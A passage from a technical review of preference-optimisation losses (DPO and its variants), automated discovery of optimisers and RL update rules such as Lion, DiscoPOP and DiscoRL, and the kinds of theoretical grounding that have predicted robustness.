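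Razin and colleagues explained this with the vectors that represent tokens in a language model. The model scores each possible next token by multiplying the token's vector by a vector for the context, coordinate by coordinate, and adding up the results. A DPO step moves the context vector in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. In a made-up example, the chosen token "No" is (1, 1), the rejected token "Never" is (2, 0), and a third token, "Yes", is (−1, 1), where the first coordinate measures how negative a word is. The step, in the direction (−1, 1), changes their scores by 0, −2 and +2. "Yes" gains most because the step moves away from a strongly negative word. The more two responses have in common, the less their difference reflects what makes the chosen one good.

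For longer responses, the analysis led to CHES, a similarity score based on the model's internal vectors. Razin and colleagues used it to rank the pairs in a standard preference dataset, took 512 pairs from each of five points in the ranking, and trained on each subset separately. The higher the subset's score, the more the probability of the chosen responses fell. Two simpler measures of similarity, including the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, didn't predict this drop. The theory assumes that training can adjust each internal vector freely, which isn't true of real networks, but its prediction still held in them.

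In a final experiment, Razin and colleagues showed that displacement can undo safety training. They used DPO to try to make two models that already refused most unsafe requests refuse more often. Each model wrote its own pairs of responses, and for more than 70 percent of the prompts both were refusals. Gemma-2B-IT's refusal rate fell from 80.5 to 54.8 percent, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct's fell from 74.4 to 33.4 percent. Refusing was the only goal of the training, so the drop wasn't a trade-off with helpfulness. When the researchers kept only the 5 percent of pairs with the lowest scores, after correcting for length, refusal rates rose. Adding a term to the loss that directly rewards the chosen response also prevented the drop, but it raised refusal rates less than filtering did.

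*Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2025) offers another explanation. If the chosen response has a probability of 0.02 and the rejected one 0.001, the DPO loss is 20 times as sensitive to a small change in the rejected response's probability as to the same change in the chosen one's. DPO may therefore suppress bad responses more than it promotes good ones. But the analysis assumes that training on one response barely affects the scores of others, so it can't explain why "Yes" becomes more likely when a model learns to prefer "No" to "Never".

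The chosen response's probability should sometimes fall. Suppose three responses start out equally likely, have rewards of 1, 0 and 3, and β is 1. The best policy gives them probabilities of 11, 4 and 84 percent. If the dataset compares only the first two, the chosen response should still fall from 33 to 11 percent, because the third response is better even though it isn't in the data. Song and colleagues showed that a model can sometimes find such a response by generalising from the comparisons in the dataset. Razin and colleagues agree that displacement is often harmless in general training, since DPO has improved many models. The danger is greatest when developers train an already good model on pairs of similar responses, as they often do in repeated rounds of safety training.

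### The case for DPO

Two-stage training also depends on assumptions that fail in practice, including that the reward model can represent the true reward. Developers often make the reward model much smaller than the policy. For example, OpenAI used a 6-billion-parameter reward model for a 175-billion-parameter language model in its 2022 paper on training models to follow instructions. Shi and colleagues proved that if the reward model is too weak but the policy is flexible enough, DPO does at least as well as two-stage training and sometimes better. They confirmed this on GPT-2 Large by training every layer of the policy but only the last part of the reward model. If both are too weak, either method can do better.

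Two-stage training also assumes that reinforcement learning finds the best policy for the reward model, which PPO may not do. When Rafailov and colleagues trained a model to write positive film reviews, DPO reached a higher reward than PPO at every level of KL divergence, even when PPO had access to the true reward. The task was small and simple, but the result shows that skipping reinforcement learning can avoid some errors, even though it can cause others.

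The argument that a reward model needs less data is also weaker than it looks. Shi and colleagues point out that DPO's task is harder, because the probability of each token has to reflect the reward of everything that may follow it. They proved that if the true reward depends on only k of d features, a reward model's error can shrink as k ln(d)/n with n comparisons, while DPO's error shrinks only as d/n. But reaching the faster rate requires finding the best k features, which generally takes too much computation. For a practical method, they proved only that the error is at most of order √(k ln(d)/n), which is larger than d/n when n is large enough for their lower limit on DPO's error to apply. Their experiments are better evidence. With 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, reward models predicted preferences better than DPO's implicit rewards as the data became scarcer.

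DPO's practical advantages don't depend on the equivalence. It needs no separate reward model and generates no text during training, and Rafailov and colleagues reported that it worked with almost no tuning. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) adds that people first had to discover which data to use and that DPO needs surprisingly low learning rates. DPO then spread quickly. Zephyr-β used it in October 2023, and Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 2 and 3, and Nemotron 4 340B later used DPO or one of its variants. Low learning rates may partly explain why the failures weren't worse, since a model that stays close to the reference policy has less chance to shift probability to responses that nobody compared.

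## Do DPO variants with a better theoretical case perform better?

DPO has dozens of variants. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang et al., 2025) attributes interest in DPO partly to its theoretical elegance. Some variants fix a flaw that theorists found in DPO's derivation, while others drop parts of the derivation for practical reasons. If theory were a good guide to performance, the first kind should perform better. In controlled comparisons it mostly hasn't, although the comparisons often disagree.

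### What each variant was meant to repair

The DPO loss depends on h, the gap between the log ratios of the chosen response y_w and the rejected response y_l:

h = ln(π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) − ln(π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l))

If h is 5, training has multiplied the ratio of the chosen response's probability to the rejected one's by 148. The DPO loss, −ln σ(βh), keeps falling as h rises.

This causes trouble when people nearly always agree. Identity preference optimisation (IPO), by Mohammad Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, has the strongest theoretical case of the main variants because it targets this problem and doesn't assume that a reward lies behind people's choices. Its loss is

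(h − 1/(2β))²

The square gives h a target, so training stops increasing h once it reaches that target. With β = 0.1, if 75 percent of people prefer the chosen response, the DPO loss is lowest at h = 11 and the IPO loss at h = 2.5. If 99 percent prefer it, the values are 46 and 4.9. If everyone prefers it, the DPO loss keeps falling as h grows, while the IPO loss is lowest at h = 5.

Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) is motivated by prospect theory, a psychological account of how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point. KTO treats each response on its own as good or bad, so developers can use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings instead of preference pairs. But prospect theory describes human decisions and doesn't imply that a language model will learn better from KTO's loss function. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) adds that KTO's training doesn't follow the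 exact gradient of its stated loss, which could in principle stop it from converging.

Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) drops the separate stage of imitating good responses. It also drops the reference policy, which saves the memory for a second model. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that ORPO adds the usual imitation loss on the chosen response to a term that compares the odds of the chosen and rejected responses, where the odds of a probability p are p/(1 − p).

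Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, also dropped the reference policy. Their loss uses a(y), the average log probability of a response's tokens:

−ln σ(βa(y_w) − βa(y_l) − γ)

The margin γ makes training push harder for a clear gap between the two responses. Meng and colleagues objected mainly that DPO's implicit reward can favour one response while the model is still more likely to write the other. Suppose both responses have 40 tokens, and the reference policy gives the chosen one a log probability of −60 and the rejected one −40. If training changes these to −55 and −45, h is 10 and DPO ranks the pair correctly, but the model is still about 22,000 times more likely to write the rejected response. Meng and colleagues found that the chosen response had the lower average log probability in about half of the training pairs.

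This is consistent with DPO's derivation, because the KL penalty is supposed to preserve some of the reference policy's preferences. SimPO also breaks the derivation by dividing each response's log-probability by its length. The ln Z term, which cancels in DPO, wouldn't cancel if it were divided by a different length for each response. But when Meng and colleagues removed the division, one model wrote long, repetitive responses, and its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 21.5 to 11.9 percent. Removing only the margin lowered it to 16.8 percent.

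SimPO used about 20 percent less time and 10 percent less memory than a standard DPO implementation. Meng and colleagues acknowledged that it needs a more rigorous theoretical analysis, and that without a reference policy the model could in principle reach a low loss while its responses get worse.

### Twenty losses on grade-school mathematics

Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, tested DPO and 19 variants on a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5. Li trained the model five times with each loss, using different random seeds, and measured its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The preference pairs came from the model's own answers to GSM8K's training problems.

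None of the variants significantly beat DPO, which averaged 49.8 percent. ORPO came first with 53.9, IPO scored 52.4 and KTO 50.5. SimPO came last with 38.2, 11.5 points below DPO, and was the only variant that differed significantly from it.

The lack of a significant winner is weak evidence that the losses are equally good. Because there were 19 comparisons, Li set the significance threshold at p = 0.0026 instead of the usual 0.05, and ORPO's 4.1-point lead missed it with a p-value of 0.013. DPO's scores had a standard deviation of 2.3 points. If another loss varied as much, it would need a true advantage of nearly 8 points for this test to detect it 80 percent of the time. Li gives the detectable difference as 1 point, which is hard to believe when a measured lead of 4.1 points was not significant.

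A bug in how the program passed seeds to the data loader also gave 12 of the 20 loss functions exactly the same final training loss in all five runs, so these runs weren't proper repeats. Li fixed the bug and reran DPO, IPO, KTO and SimPO three times each. Their ranking stayed the same, with IPO 3.2 points ahead of DPO.

SimPO probably did poorly more because of its settings than because of its loss. Li used one learning rate for every loss and ran SimPO with β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5, while Meng and colleagues recommend a β of 2.0 to 2.5. SimPO pushes for a gap of γ/β between the average log probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses' tokens. In Li's runs the target gap was 5, so the chosen response's tokens had to be about 148 times as probable on average as the rejected response's. Meng and colleagues' settings give a target gap of 0.12 to 0.8, or a factor of 1.1 to 2.2.

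With the same settings, SimPO scored highest at 7 billion parameters with 85.8 percent, followed by DPO (83.9), IPO (81.4), KTO (80.2) and plain imitation of correct solutions (76.4). Li calls this a complete reversal of the ranking, but the reversal depends on how strictly the test grades answer format. Under a looser rule, DPO led with 85.0 and SimPO fell to fourth of the five with 81.0. Formatting had an even larger effect at 3 billion parameters. In one run, DPO raised the model's strict score from 10.7 to 16.5 percent but lowered its score under the looser rule from 62.9 to 42.9.

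The differences also nearly disappeared outside the problems Li used for training. The scores of five methods spanned 19.3 points on GSM8K at 1.5 billion parameters, but only 0.54 points on MATH, a harder set of problems. Li worked alone and used one family of models, so it is important to check the ranking against other groups' comparisons.

### Comparisons that tuned each loss

Meng and colleagues tuned every loss they compared with SimPO. SimPO beat DPO by 3.8 to 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 across four set-ups with 7- and 8-billion-parameter models. IPO, KTO and ORPO scored below DPO in all four.

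SimPO's lead may be partly due to the range of settings Meng and colleagues searched. They tried 12 combinations of SimPO's own settings but only three values of β for DPO, none below 0.01. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) later searched lower values of β on similar models with the same preference dataset. DPO's best β was 0.003 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.005 for Mistral 7B. IPO's best was 0.001 for both, a tenth of the lowest value Meng and colleagues had tried for it.

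Gorbatovski and colleagues compared eight losses, trying at least six values of β for each and usually several learning rates. SimPO's advantage over DPO shrank, and on mathematics it disappeared. When they trained Qwen 2.5 on step-by-step solutions, SimPO averaged 1.3 points below DPO on six mathematics tests at both 7 and 14 billion parameters. On GSM8K alone, it was 4.0 points behind at 7 billion and 1.5 behind at 14 billion, much smaller gaps than Li found in a smaller model. SimPO's best β was 20, which was 200 times the value Li used.

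Similarly, AlphaPO, a relative of SimPO that also has no reference policy, was 8.1 points behind DPO in Li's study, but with tuning it came within 1.5 points on GSM8K at 7 billion parameters. Untuned settings therefore probably explain much of the apparent weakness of SimPO and AlphaPO in Li's ranking.

ORPO was designed to combine imitation and preference training in a single stage for practicality, but it performed better when Gorbatovski and colleagues separated the two. Llama 3.1 8B trained with single-stage ORPO won 14.8 percent of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, after adjusting for length. When they ran the imitation stage first and then trained with only ORPO's odds term, the model won 24.1 percent, about the same as the 23.4 percent it won with DPO.

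The clearest difference among the eight losses was between pairwise and pointwise ones, a distinction that had little to do with why people had proposed them. DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO are pairwise losses, which depend on the gap between the scores of two responses. The other four are pointwise losses, which push the chosen response's score up and the rejected one's down separately. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, Llama 3.1 8B scored between 19.0 and 21.5 percent with the pairwise losses and between 13.5 and 17.3 percent with the pointwise ones. The pairwise losses also did better in every comparison on Mistral 7B. On an easier summarisation task with a 3-billion-parameter model, the two groups performed about equally well.

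Gorbatovski and colleagues explain this by how the losses handle pairs that the model already ranks correctly. Suppose the preferred response to a prompt has a score of 3 and the rejected one has a score of 1. A pairwise loss changes these scores little, but a pointwise loss keeps pushing the rejected response's score down towards negative values, which uses up capacity needed for harder pairs. They tested this idea on tiny networks with one to eight hidden units. When some prompts had higher scores overall than others, pairwise losses had a clear advantage with three units, but all the losses did equally well with more than four. This is consistent with the results on language models but doesn't show that they have the same cause. KTO wasn't tested, but it also treats responses separately and may have the same weakness.

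*RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 methods in more than 3,500 training runs on a 2-billion-parameter model, trying three values for each of three settings per method. A 7-billion-parameter model judged each trained model against the starting model. On summaries of Reddit posts, IPO and DPO each beat the starting model 69 percent of the time. On helpful and harmless conversation, DPO again won 69 percent of the time, but IPO won only 51 percent. The judge was only about 70 percent accurate and the test used 200 prompts, so small gaps mean little, but an 18-point gap is too large to dismiss.

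### PPO, DPO and new responses

PPO has the model write new responses during training, while DPO normally learns from a fixed set. Two groups compared them in 2024. Shusheng Xu and colleagues analysed DPO's weaknesses and, according to Ma and colleagues, confirmed them in experiments. Hamish Ivison and colleagues found that PPO slightly outperformed DPO on several benchmarks, according to Spangher and colleagues. Interconnects' *RLHF roundup*, which appears to describe the same project, reports that switching to PPO on the same data added 1.2 points. A much larger reward model improved some benchmarks but not others.

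More recent results suggest that some of PPO's advantage came from the new responses. Spangher and colleagues ran DPO online, on new responses, and it scored 69 percent on both summaries and conversation, compared with 58 and 59 percent for their version of PPO. They didn't test ordinary DPO, so their results don't show how much the new responses contributed.

Li compared ordinary DPO with a form of GRPO, which generates new responses during training. On GSM8K, GRPO scored 32.5 percent against DPO's 34.0 at 0.5 billion parameters, but 58.0 against 49.1 at 1.5 billion. Li suggests that the larger model solved enough problems to learn from its own correct answers. GRPO took more than eight times as much computing time, and its lead over DPO on MATH was less than 0.1 points.

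Plain imitation of correct solutions also beat DPO on GSM8K, scoring 54.4 percent, so part of GRPO's lead may not come from new responses. Li's reinforcement learning results also need some caution. CISPO scored only 5.2 percent in Li's study, well below the untrained model's 31.2 percent, even though it was stable in Khatri and colleagues' much larger runs, which suggests a problem with Li's settings or code.

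### Did a loss's origin predict its rank?

The table compares the five losses across these studies. Scores are percentages, and only scores in the same row are comparable.

| Test | DPO | IPO | KTO | ORPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues, AlpacaEval 2, average of four set-ups | 25.1 | 20.5 | 21.2 | 20.0 | 30.1 |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues, Arena-Hard, Llama 8B | 19.0 | 19.1 | – | 20.9 | 21.5 |
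| Gorbatovski and colleagues, mathematics, Qwen 14B | 32.8 | 32.3 | – | 32.8 | 31.5 |
| Li, GSM8K, 1.5B | 49.8 | 52.4 | 50.5 | 53.9 | 38.2 |
| Li, GSM8K, 7B, strict scoring | 83.9 | 81.4 | 80.2 | – | 85.8 |
| Spangher and colleagues, summaries, 2B | 69 | 69 | 57 | – | – |
| Spangher and colleagues, conversation, 2B | 69 | 51 | 59 | – | – |

The variants' theoretical origins did not predict their rank. IPO has the best theoretical case, but it clearly beats DPO in only one row and is well behind in three. SimPO discards the most of DPO's derivation and finishes first in three rows and last in two, while KTO never finishes first.

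The type of task predicted performance somewhat better. ORPO did well on mathematics in both Li's and Gorbatovski's studies. It also had the highest GSM8K score of these five losses in three of Meng and colleagues' four set-ups, even though their training data were mostly about general helpfulness. Meng and colleagues think ORPO's imitation term protects the model's mathematical ability. This could be because a term that directly rewards the chosen response keeps that response's probability from falling, as Razin and colleagues found. But ORPO without the imitation term also did well in Gorbatovski's tests, so the term can't be the whole explanation.

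The derivation seems to have helped DPO against ad hoc losses of about the same age. RRHF and SLiC-HF, both from 2023, also raise the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones, but neither uses a reference policy or follows from the two-stage objective. DPO beat both on AlpacaEval 2 in all four of Meng and colleagues' set-ups, by 1.5 to 13.4 points. SimPO later beat DPO in the same tests without a reference policy, so it's unclear which part of the derivation helped.

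The best settings in Gorbatovski and colleagues' experiments may explain why IPO's repair made so little difference. With β = 0.001, IPO's target for h is 500. If h reached 50 during training, already a huge change in the model's preferences, IPO would still push that pair 90 percent as hard as at the start, and DPO with β = 0.003 would push it 93 percent as hard. Each loss therefore pushes almost every pair about equally hard, so the safeguard that distinguishes IPO from DPO has almost no effect.

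## Do update rules found by automated search beat derived ones?

A derivation starts from an objective and works towards an update rule. Researchers can also have a computer generate thousands of candidate rules, train a model with each and keep whichever works best. People couldn't do this much trial and error by hand, so it is a good test of how much a derivation adds. Automated searches have found rules that beat derived ones on some tasks, but most of these searches started from rules that people had already designed.

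### How the search works

A search starts with a space of candidate update rules, such as short programs, formulas or neural networks. An inner loop trains a model with one candidate, and an outer loop uses the model's score to choose what to try next. Training a full-size model for each candidate would take too much compute, so researchers score candidates on small tasks and then test the winner on tasks that weren't used to select it.

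Google Research's *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* describes a search that needed little compute. The search kept a population of about 300 candidate loss functions, seeded with hand-designed methods such as DQN, which trains a network to predict the future reward of each action. It repeatedly made small random changes (mutations) to candidates and scored the results. Good loss functions appeared after 20,000 to 50,000 mutations, which took about three days on ordinary processors.

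The final test on unseen tasks matters because a search can overfit the tasks it uses, just as a model can overfit its training data. *DiscoGen* (2026) generates practice problems for automated discovery with this risk in mind. In one, an AI agent improves a reinforcement learning method on the games Breakout and Freeway, and is also judged on games it can't see.

### Lion

In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) searched for an optimiser that could replace AdamW. The candidates were programs built from 45 mathematical functions. Good programs are so rare that the best of more than 2 million random ones was much worse than AdamW, so the researchers started the search from AdamW itself. At each step, the search picked two programs from a population of 1,000, copied the better one, mutated the copy and discarded the oldest program. Scoring a program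 took up to 20 minutes on one chip, and the whole search took about 3,000 chip-days.

Many programs kept improving on the small tasks while getting worse on a task about 500 times larger. In half of 50 searches, this began early. Chen and colleagues therefore tested promising programs on larger and larger tasks and dropped any that fell behind the baseline.

The winning program contained an arcsine, a hyperbolic cosine and a clipping step, which the researchers removed without any loss of quality. It also divided a number by the square root of its own square, which is a roundabout way to get the number's sign. After they simplified it by hand, the program became Lion:

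uₜ = sign(0.9mₜ₋₁ + 0.1gₜ)

mₜ = 0.99mₜ₋₁ + 0.01gₜ

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η(uₜ + λθₜ)

Here m is the momentum and λ is the weight decay. If the momentum is 0.02 and the new gradient is −0.3, the first line gives 0.018 − 0.03 = −0.012, so the step changes direction at once, but the momentum only falls to 0.0168. Lion's step therefore responds quickly to the latest gradient, while its momentum still averages gradients over a long history.

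On a small image classifier, Lion reached 79.5 percent accuracy, compared with 78.9 for AdamW, but only 78.2 when both lines of its update rule used the same constant. Researchers had already used the sign of the gradient, so the search mainly contributed the second constant.

Lion transferred well to image tasks more than 10,000 times larger than those used in the search. A larger image classifier reached 77.4 percent accuracy with Lion and 75.5 with AdamW, after Chen and colleagues tuned the learning rate and weight decay of both. Lion's lead shrank from 2.0 to 0.7 points when they altered the training images more heavily. Two optimisers from an earlier automated search did worse than AdamW in the same tests.

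The results on language were weaker from the start. Models with 1.1 to 7.5 billion parameters predicted text equally well throughout training whether they used Lion or Adafactor, a relative of Adam that uses less memory. The models trained with Lion scored 0.4 to 1.0 points higher on average on other language tasks, but Chen and colleagues considered text prediction arguably the more reliable measure.

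*Pre-Training LLMs on a budget* (2025) notes that a later group didn't confirm Lion's advantage. When that group trained a 355-million-parameter model, AdamW did slightly better than Lion, and the group's own optimiser, Sophia, did better than both. Unequal tuning could explain Sophia's lead but not why AdamW beat Lion. In Wen and colleagues' better-tuned comparison, methods that scale each weight separately, as Lion does, improved on AdamW less than methods that use whole matrices did.

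Researchers later explained much of Lion. Bernstein and Newhouse's steepest-descent argument accounts for its sign step. *Muon is a Nuclear Lion King* places Lion in the same theoretical family as Muon. With a weight decay coefficient of λ, Lion limits the size of each weight to 1/λ, while Muon limits each singular value of a weight matrix to 1/λ. Chen and colleagues used λ = 10 with Lion for one image classifier, which keeps every weight between −0.1 and 0.1. For their largest language model they used λ = 0.01, so the limit was 100 and probably had no effect.

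Other methods have since used Lion's sign step. *OLion* (2026) combines it with Muon's orthogonalisation and reports faster training than with Lion, Muon or AdamW on language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The comparison used default settings for Muon and AdamW, so the size of the lead is uncertain. *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) describes a separate evolutionary search that also produced a sign-based update but kept Adam's scaling. Its training runs lasted only 500 steps, which may have favoured settings that react quickly.

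### DiscoPOP

In *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, Lu, Chan and colleagues (2024) showed GPT-4 several existing preference losses with their scores and asked it to write a new one in code. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with the new loss, gave GPT-4 the score and asked for another, about 100 times in all. The score came from MT-Bench, a set of conversations in which GPT-4 also graded the trained model's replies out of 10.

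Theory shaped this search directly. According to *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization* (2024), the search kept DPO's structure and replaced only the function applied to βh, where h is again the gap between the two responses' log ratios. Hand-made variants such as IPO also differ from DPO only in this function. All seven new losses that Lu and colleagues catalogued reuse DPO's function, and six combine it with another known function.

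The table compares DPO with four of these losses. The last two columns give length-adjusted win rates, in percent, on tasks the search didn't use.

| Loss | MT-Bench, used for selection | AlpacaEval 2.0, against GPT-4 | Summaries, against human-written ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 7.89 | 12.8 | 82.8 |
| DBAQL | 7.98 | 11.4 | 78.7 |
| AQL | 7.95 | 13.6 | 68.9 |
| AQFL | 7.93 | 15.6 | 76.2 |
| DiscoPOP | 7.92 | 14.8 | 81.9 |

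DBAQL had the highest score in the search but did worse than DPO on both other tasks. The differences on MT-Bench were also tiny. Another DPO model, trained by Hugging Face with the same recipe, scored 7.81, so two runs of DPO differed by more than DiscoPOP's lead over DPO. Lu and colleagues singled out DiscoPOP partly because it did well on the unseen tasks, so those tasks are a less independent test of it. DiscoPOP still made an encouraging gain on AlpacaEval, but it didn't beat DPO on summaries.

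DiscoPOP's formula is a blend of two losses:

(1 − s) ln(1 + e^(−βh)) + s e^(−βh), where s = σ(βh/0.05)

The first part of the blend is the DPO loss, and the second dominates once the model clearly favours the chosen response. At the start of training, h is 0 and the loss is 0.85. Raising βh to 0.05 increases the loss to 0.88, while lowering it to −0.05 reduces the loss to 0.81, so for a pair of responses considered alone, the first update favours the *rejected* response. The loss also has a local minimum near βh = −0.12, where training could get stuck. A derivation from the Bradley-Terry model would rule this out, because in that model a higher h always makes the human choice more probable.

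Lu and colleagues suggested that the odd region might act as a kind of curriculum, but they didn't test this. When they trained a small model to write positive film reviews with β = 0.01, it mostly wrote negative ones, and they suspected it was stuck in the local minimum. Training also collapsed when β was 2.5 or higher. The search had used only β = 0.05, so nothing in it selected for a loss that works at other values. In later tests by Gorbatovski and colleagues, DPO's best β was at most a tenth of the one used in the search.

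### DiscoRL

DiscoRL (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025, *disco rl*) goes further by replacing the formula with a neural network. The network takes an agent's actions, rewards and predictions as input and outputs targets for the agent's policy and predictions. Some of the predictions have no preset meaning. The network starts with random weights, so the rule is useless at first. The outer loop trains many agents with the rule, calculates how a small change in it would have affected their rewards, and adjusts it to increase those rewards.

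The researchers trained one rule, Disco57, on 57 Atari games and tested it on two collections of unfamiliar environments. They then added those environments to the training set to produce Disco103. They report that the rules beat or compete with the best existing methods on several benchmarks, including environments neither rule had trained on, and that adding more varied environments made the rule stronger. The search required a lot of computation. According to Gaspard (2026), in *GREMLIN*, Disco103 took 60 hours on 2,048 processor cores, and even Disco57 required about 34 billion steps of experience.

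Gaspard also tested Disco103 on six games, using much smaller agents than the original researchers had. The agents received a game's state as a list of numbers instead of images, and trained for 4 million steps. The last column shows results for GREMLIN, a rule Gaspard discovered with the same procedure on 16 randomly generated games, using about 225 million steps.

| Game | DQN | Disco103 | GREMLIN |
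|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −82 | −97 | −227 |
| LunarLander | 188 | 94 | 47 |
| Breakout | 9.2 | 1.6 | 3.5 |
| Space Invaders | 297 | 220 | 178 |
| Qbert | 409 | 874 | 282 |
| Seaquest | 389 | 441 | 189 |

DQN, a hand-designed method from 2015, beat Disco103 on four of the six games. The six include four Atari games from Disco103's own training set, so Disco103's advantage may not carry over to a different agent even on familiar games. However, each average covers only five agents, and the runs were short. In addition, DQN always took the action with the highest estimated value, while Disco103's agents sampled actions from their policies. GREMLIN improved on its random starting rule on all six games but scored below DQN on each, so a low-compute version of the search didn't produce a competitive method.

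Disco103 seems to need little tuning. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) compared it with MAPPO, a multi-agent version of PPO, in 432 runs. On fresh test runs for two tasks, tuning raised Disco103's score by 0.001 and 0.016, and MAPPO's by 0.062 and 0.121. Only MAPPO's smaller gain was statistically clear. Insensitivity to tuning is convenient if the default settings work well, but it also means that users can't easily fix the rule where it does badly.

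Researchers have explained only parts of how DiscoRL works. Oh and colleagues found that its unlabelled predictions anticipate large rewards and how random the policy will be. In *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, Luo (2026) studied the memory that Disco103 carries from one update to the next. On Catch, a simple game, the rule worked with rewards scaled anywhere from a thousandth to a thousand times their normal size. When Luo reset the memory after every update, the rule worked only with rewards of normal size or larger. The memory therefore helps Disco103 cope with small rewards, but this finding doesn't provide a formula for predicting when the rule will fail.

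Luo's comparisons also show how easy it is to misread a discovered rule's advantages. After Luo reversed the controls in Catch, Disco103 seemed to recover better than DQN. But when both methods had the same amount of stored experience, DQN came out slightly ahead. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, noted a severe lack of comparisons between ways of discovering such rules, so it is also unclear whether DiscoRL's kind of search is the best.

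### AI agents as optimiser designers

AI agents can also do a researcher's whole job, reading other people's work, writing code and choosing experiments. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes giving two coding agents, Codex with GPT-5.5 and Claude Code with Opus 4.7, a version of the NanoGPT contest that fixes the model and data. Contestants may change only the optimiser and related settings, and try to reach a target loss in as few steps as possible. Muon was the usual starting point.

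Over two weeks, the agents made about 10,000 runs, using about 14,000 hours of processor time. Claude reached the target in 2,930 steps, 2 percent fewer than the 2,990 of the best human entry, and Codex reached it in 2,950. Both agents' entries added many changes to Muon and used SOAP in part of the network. Most of the main ideas came from human contestants' public entries.

Prime Intellect also ran a round in which every idea had to pass a novelty check. The agents proposed many ideas, but none improved on the baseline. The agents used models from the spring of 2026, and stronger models may do better.

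Some of the agents' failures came from poor experimental practice. They sometimes tested a new optimiser without first retuning the learning rate, and Prime Intellect thinks this made them abandon promising methods too early. It cites Shampoo and SOAP in the first round, although SOAP later became part of both winning entries. Codex also stopped some runs before the learning rate had finished falling, when a method that started slowly might still have overtaken the others. The agents also rarely tried removing components. When they did so thoroughly for Claude's entry and retuned some settings, the record improved by about 20 steps, because some components had been hurting performance.

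Prime Intellect reports no test of the winning entries on another model or dataset. At least one setting looks specific to the contest, since the learning rate schedule in Claude's entry runs to step 3,050 but training reaches the target before then. The people who proposed the individual parts explained them, but the agents understood little about how the parts interact.

### What search still needs from people

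These cases may suggest that derivation is less necessary when search takes little compute. None of the searches used a theorem to choose the winning rule, and Lion's second constant was a useful detail that the theory of sign descent hadn't supplied. DiscoRL is the best evidence for this, because its rule started from random weights, though it still relied on some human design. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, a 2020 paper by Oh, Hessel and colleagues, called it an open question whether a search could replace basic concepts such as value functions, which estimate future reward. Luo shows that Disco103 still uses a value estimate, with a scale that people designed.

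The other reading is that derivation shows which kinds of update rule are worth searching. Lion's history supports this. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their search space favoured methods like those already in use and lacked the functions needed to build K-FAC or Shampoo, though both were several years old by then. The search found a good rule in a familiar family, but it couldn't reach the matrix methods, a better family that derivations had introduced.

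The second reading fits most of the evidence better, though it gives theory slightly too much credit. Lion's search began from AdamW, which contains the heuristic from RMSProp, and Muon owes much of its success to tuning in a contest. The searches relied on good human ideas, only some of which came from derivations. The clearest example of a derived idea is the quantity h, which came from DPO's derivation and is used by every DiscoPOP candidate in the catalogue.

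## Which kinds of theoretical grounding have predicted robustness?

Derived methods have a mixed record so far, partly because a derivation can support a method in several ways. Some are better evidence than others of how the method will behave on a new task or in a larger model.

### Six kinds of grounding

A convergence guarantee is a proof that training eventually reaches a good solution, or at least settles down. An invariance is a proof that some change, such as describing the same model with different numbers, doesn't affect the result. A bound limits how much harm one update can do, and researchers often loosen it into a constraint because the original is too strict to use. An exact equivalence is a proof that a simple method gives the same result as a complicated one under ideal assumptions. A scaling prediction describes how the best setting changes as the model, batch or dataset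 grows. An explanation given afterwards accounts for the success of a method that people already use.

| Grounding | Case | Promise | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convergence guarantee | Adam | Low regret on convex problems | The proof was wrong, but Adam became the standard |
| Convergence guarantee | AMSGrad | The guarantee that Adam lacked | No consistent gain over Adam |
| Invariance | Natural gradient | The same path under any parameterisation | K-FAC, a cruder method, trained networks better |
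| Bound loosened into a constraint | TRPO | No update lowers the reward | The guarantee is empty at practical settings, but the limit helps |
| Bound loosened into a constraint | DPPO | The same for language models | Usually better than clipping, mostly in its inventors' tests |
| Exact equivalence | DPO | The same policy as two-stage training | Real models break the assumptions, but DPO is widely used |
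| Prediction about scaling | Adam's β₂ | Smaller batches need a larger β₂ | Experiments agree |
| Explanation given afterwards | PPO | Steady improvement with ideal updates | Doesn't favour PPO over its rivals |
| Explanation given afterwards | Muon with weight decay | A cap on the weights' singular values | Explains a repair that people had found by experiment |

Most kinds of theoretical grounding have only one or two cases in the table, and some cases fit more than one row. Three more cases give a better test of convergence guarantees, invariances and scaling predictions.

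### Gradient temporal-difference methods

Many reinforcement learning methods learn a value function v, which estimates the total future reward from each state. Temporal-difference (TD) learning updates this estimate after every action. It compares the value of the old state s with the reward R plus the discounted value of the new state s′:

δ = R + γv(s′) − v(s)

w ← w + αδ∇v(s)

Here w stands for the value function's parameters and α for the step size. If v(s) is 5, the reward is 1, v(s′) is 6 and γ is 0.9, then δ is 1.4 and the update raises v(s). The target, R + γv(s′), also depends on w, but the update treats it as fixed, so researchers call it a semi-gradient update.

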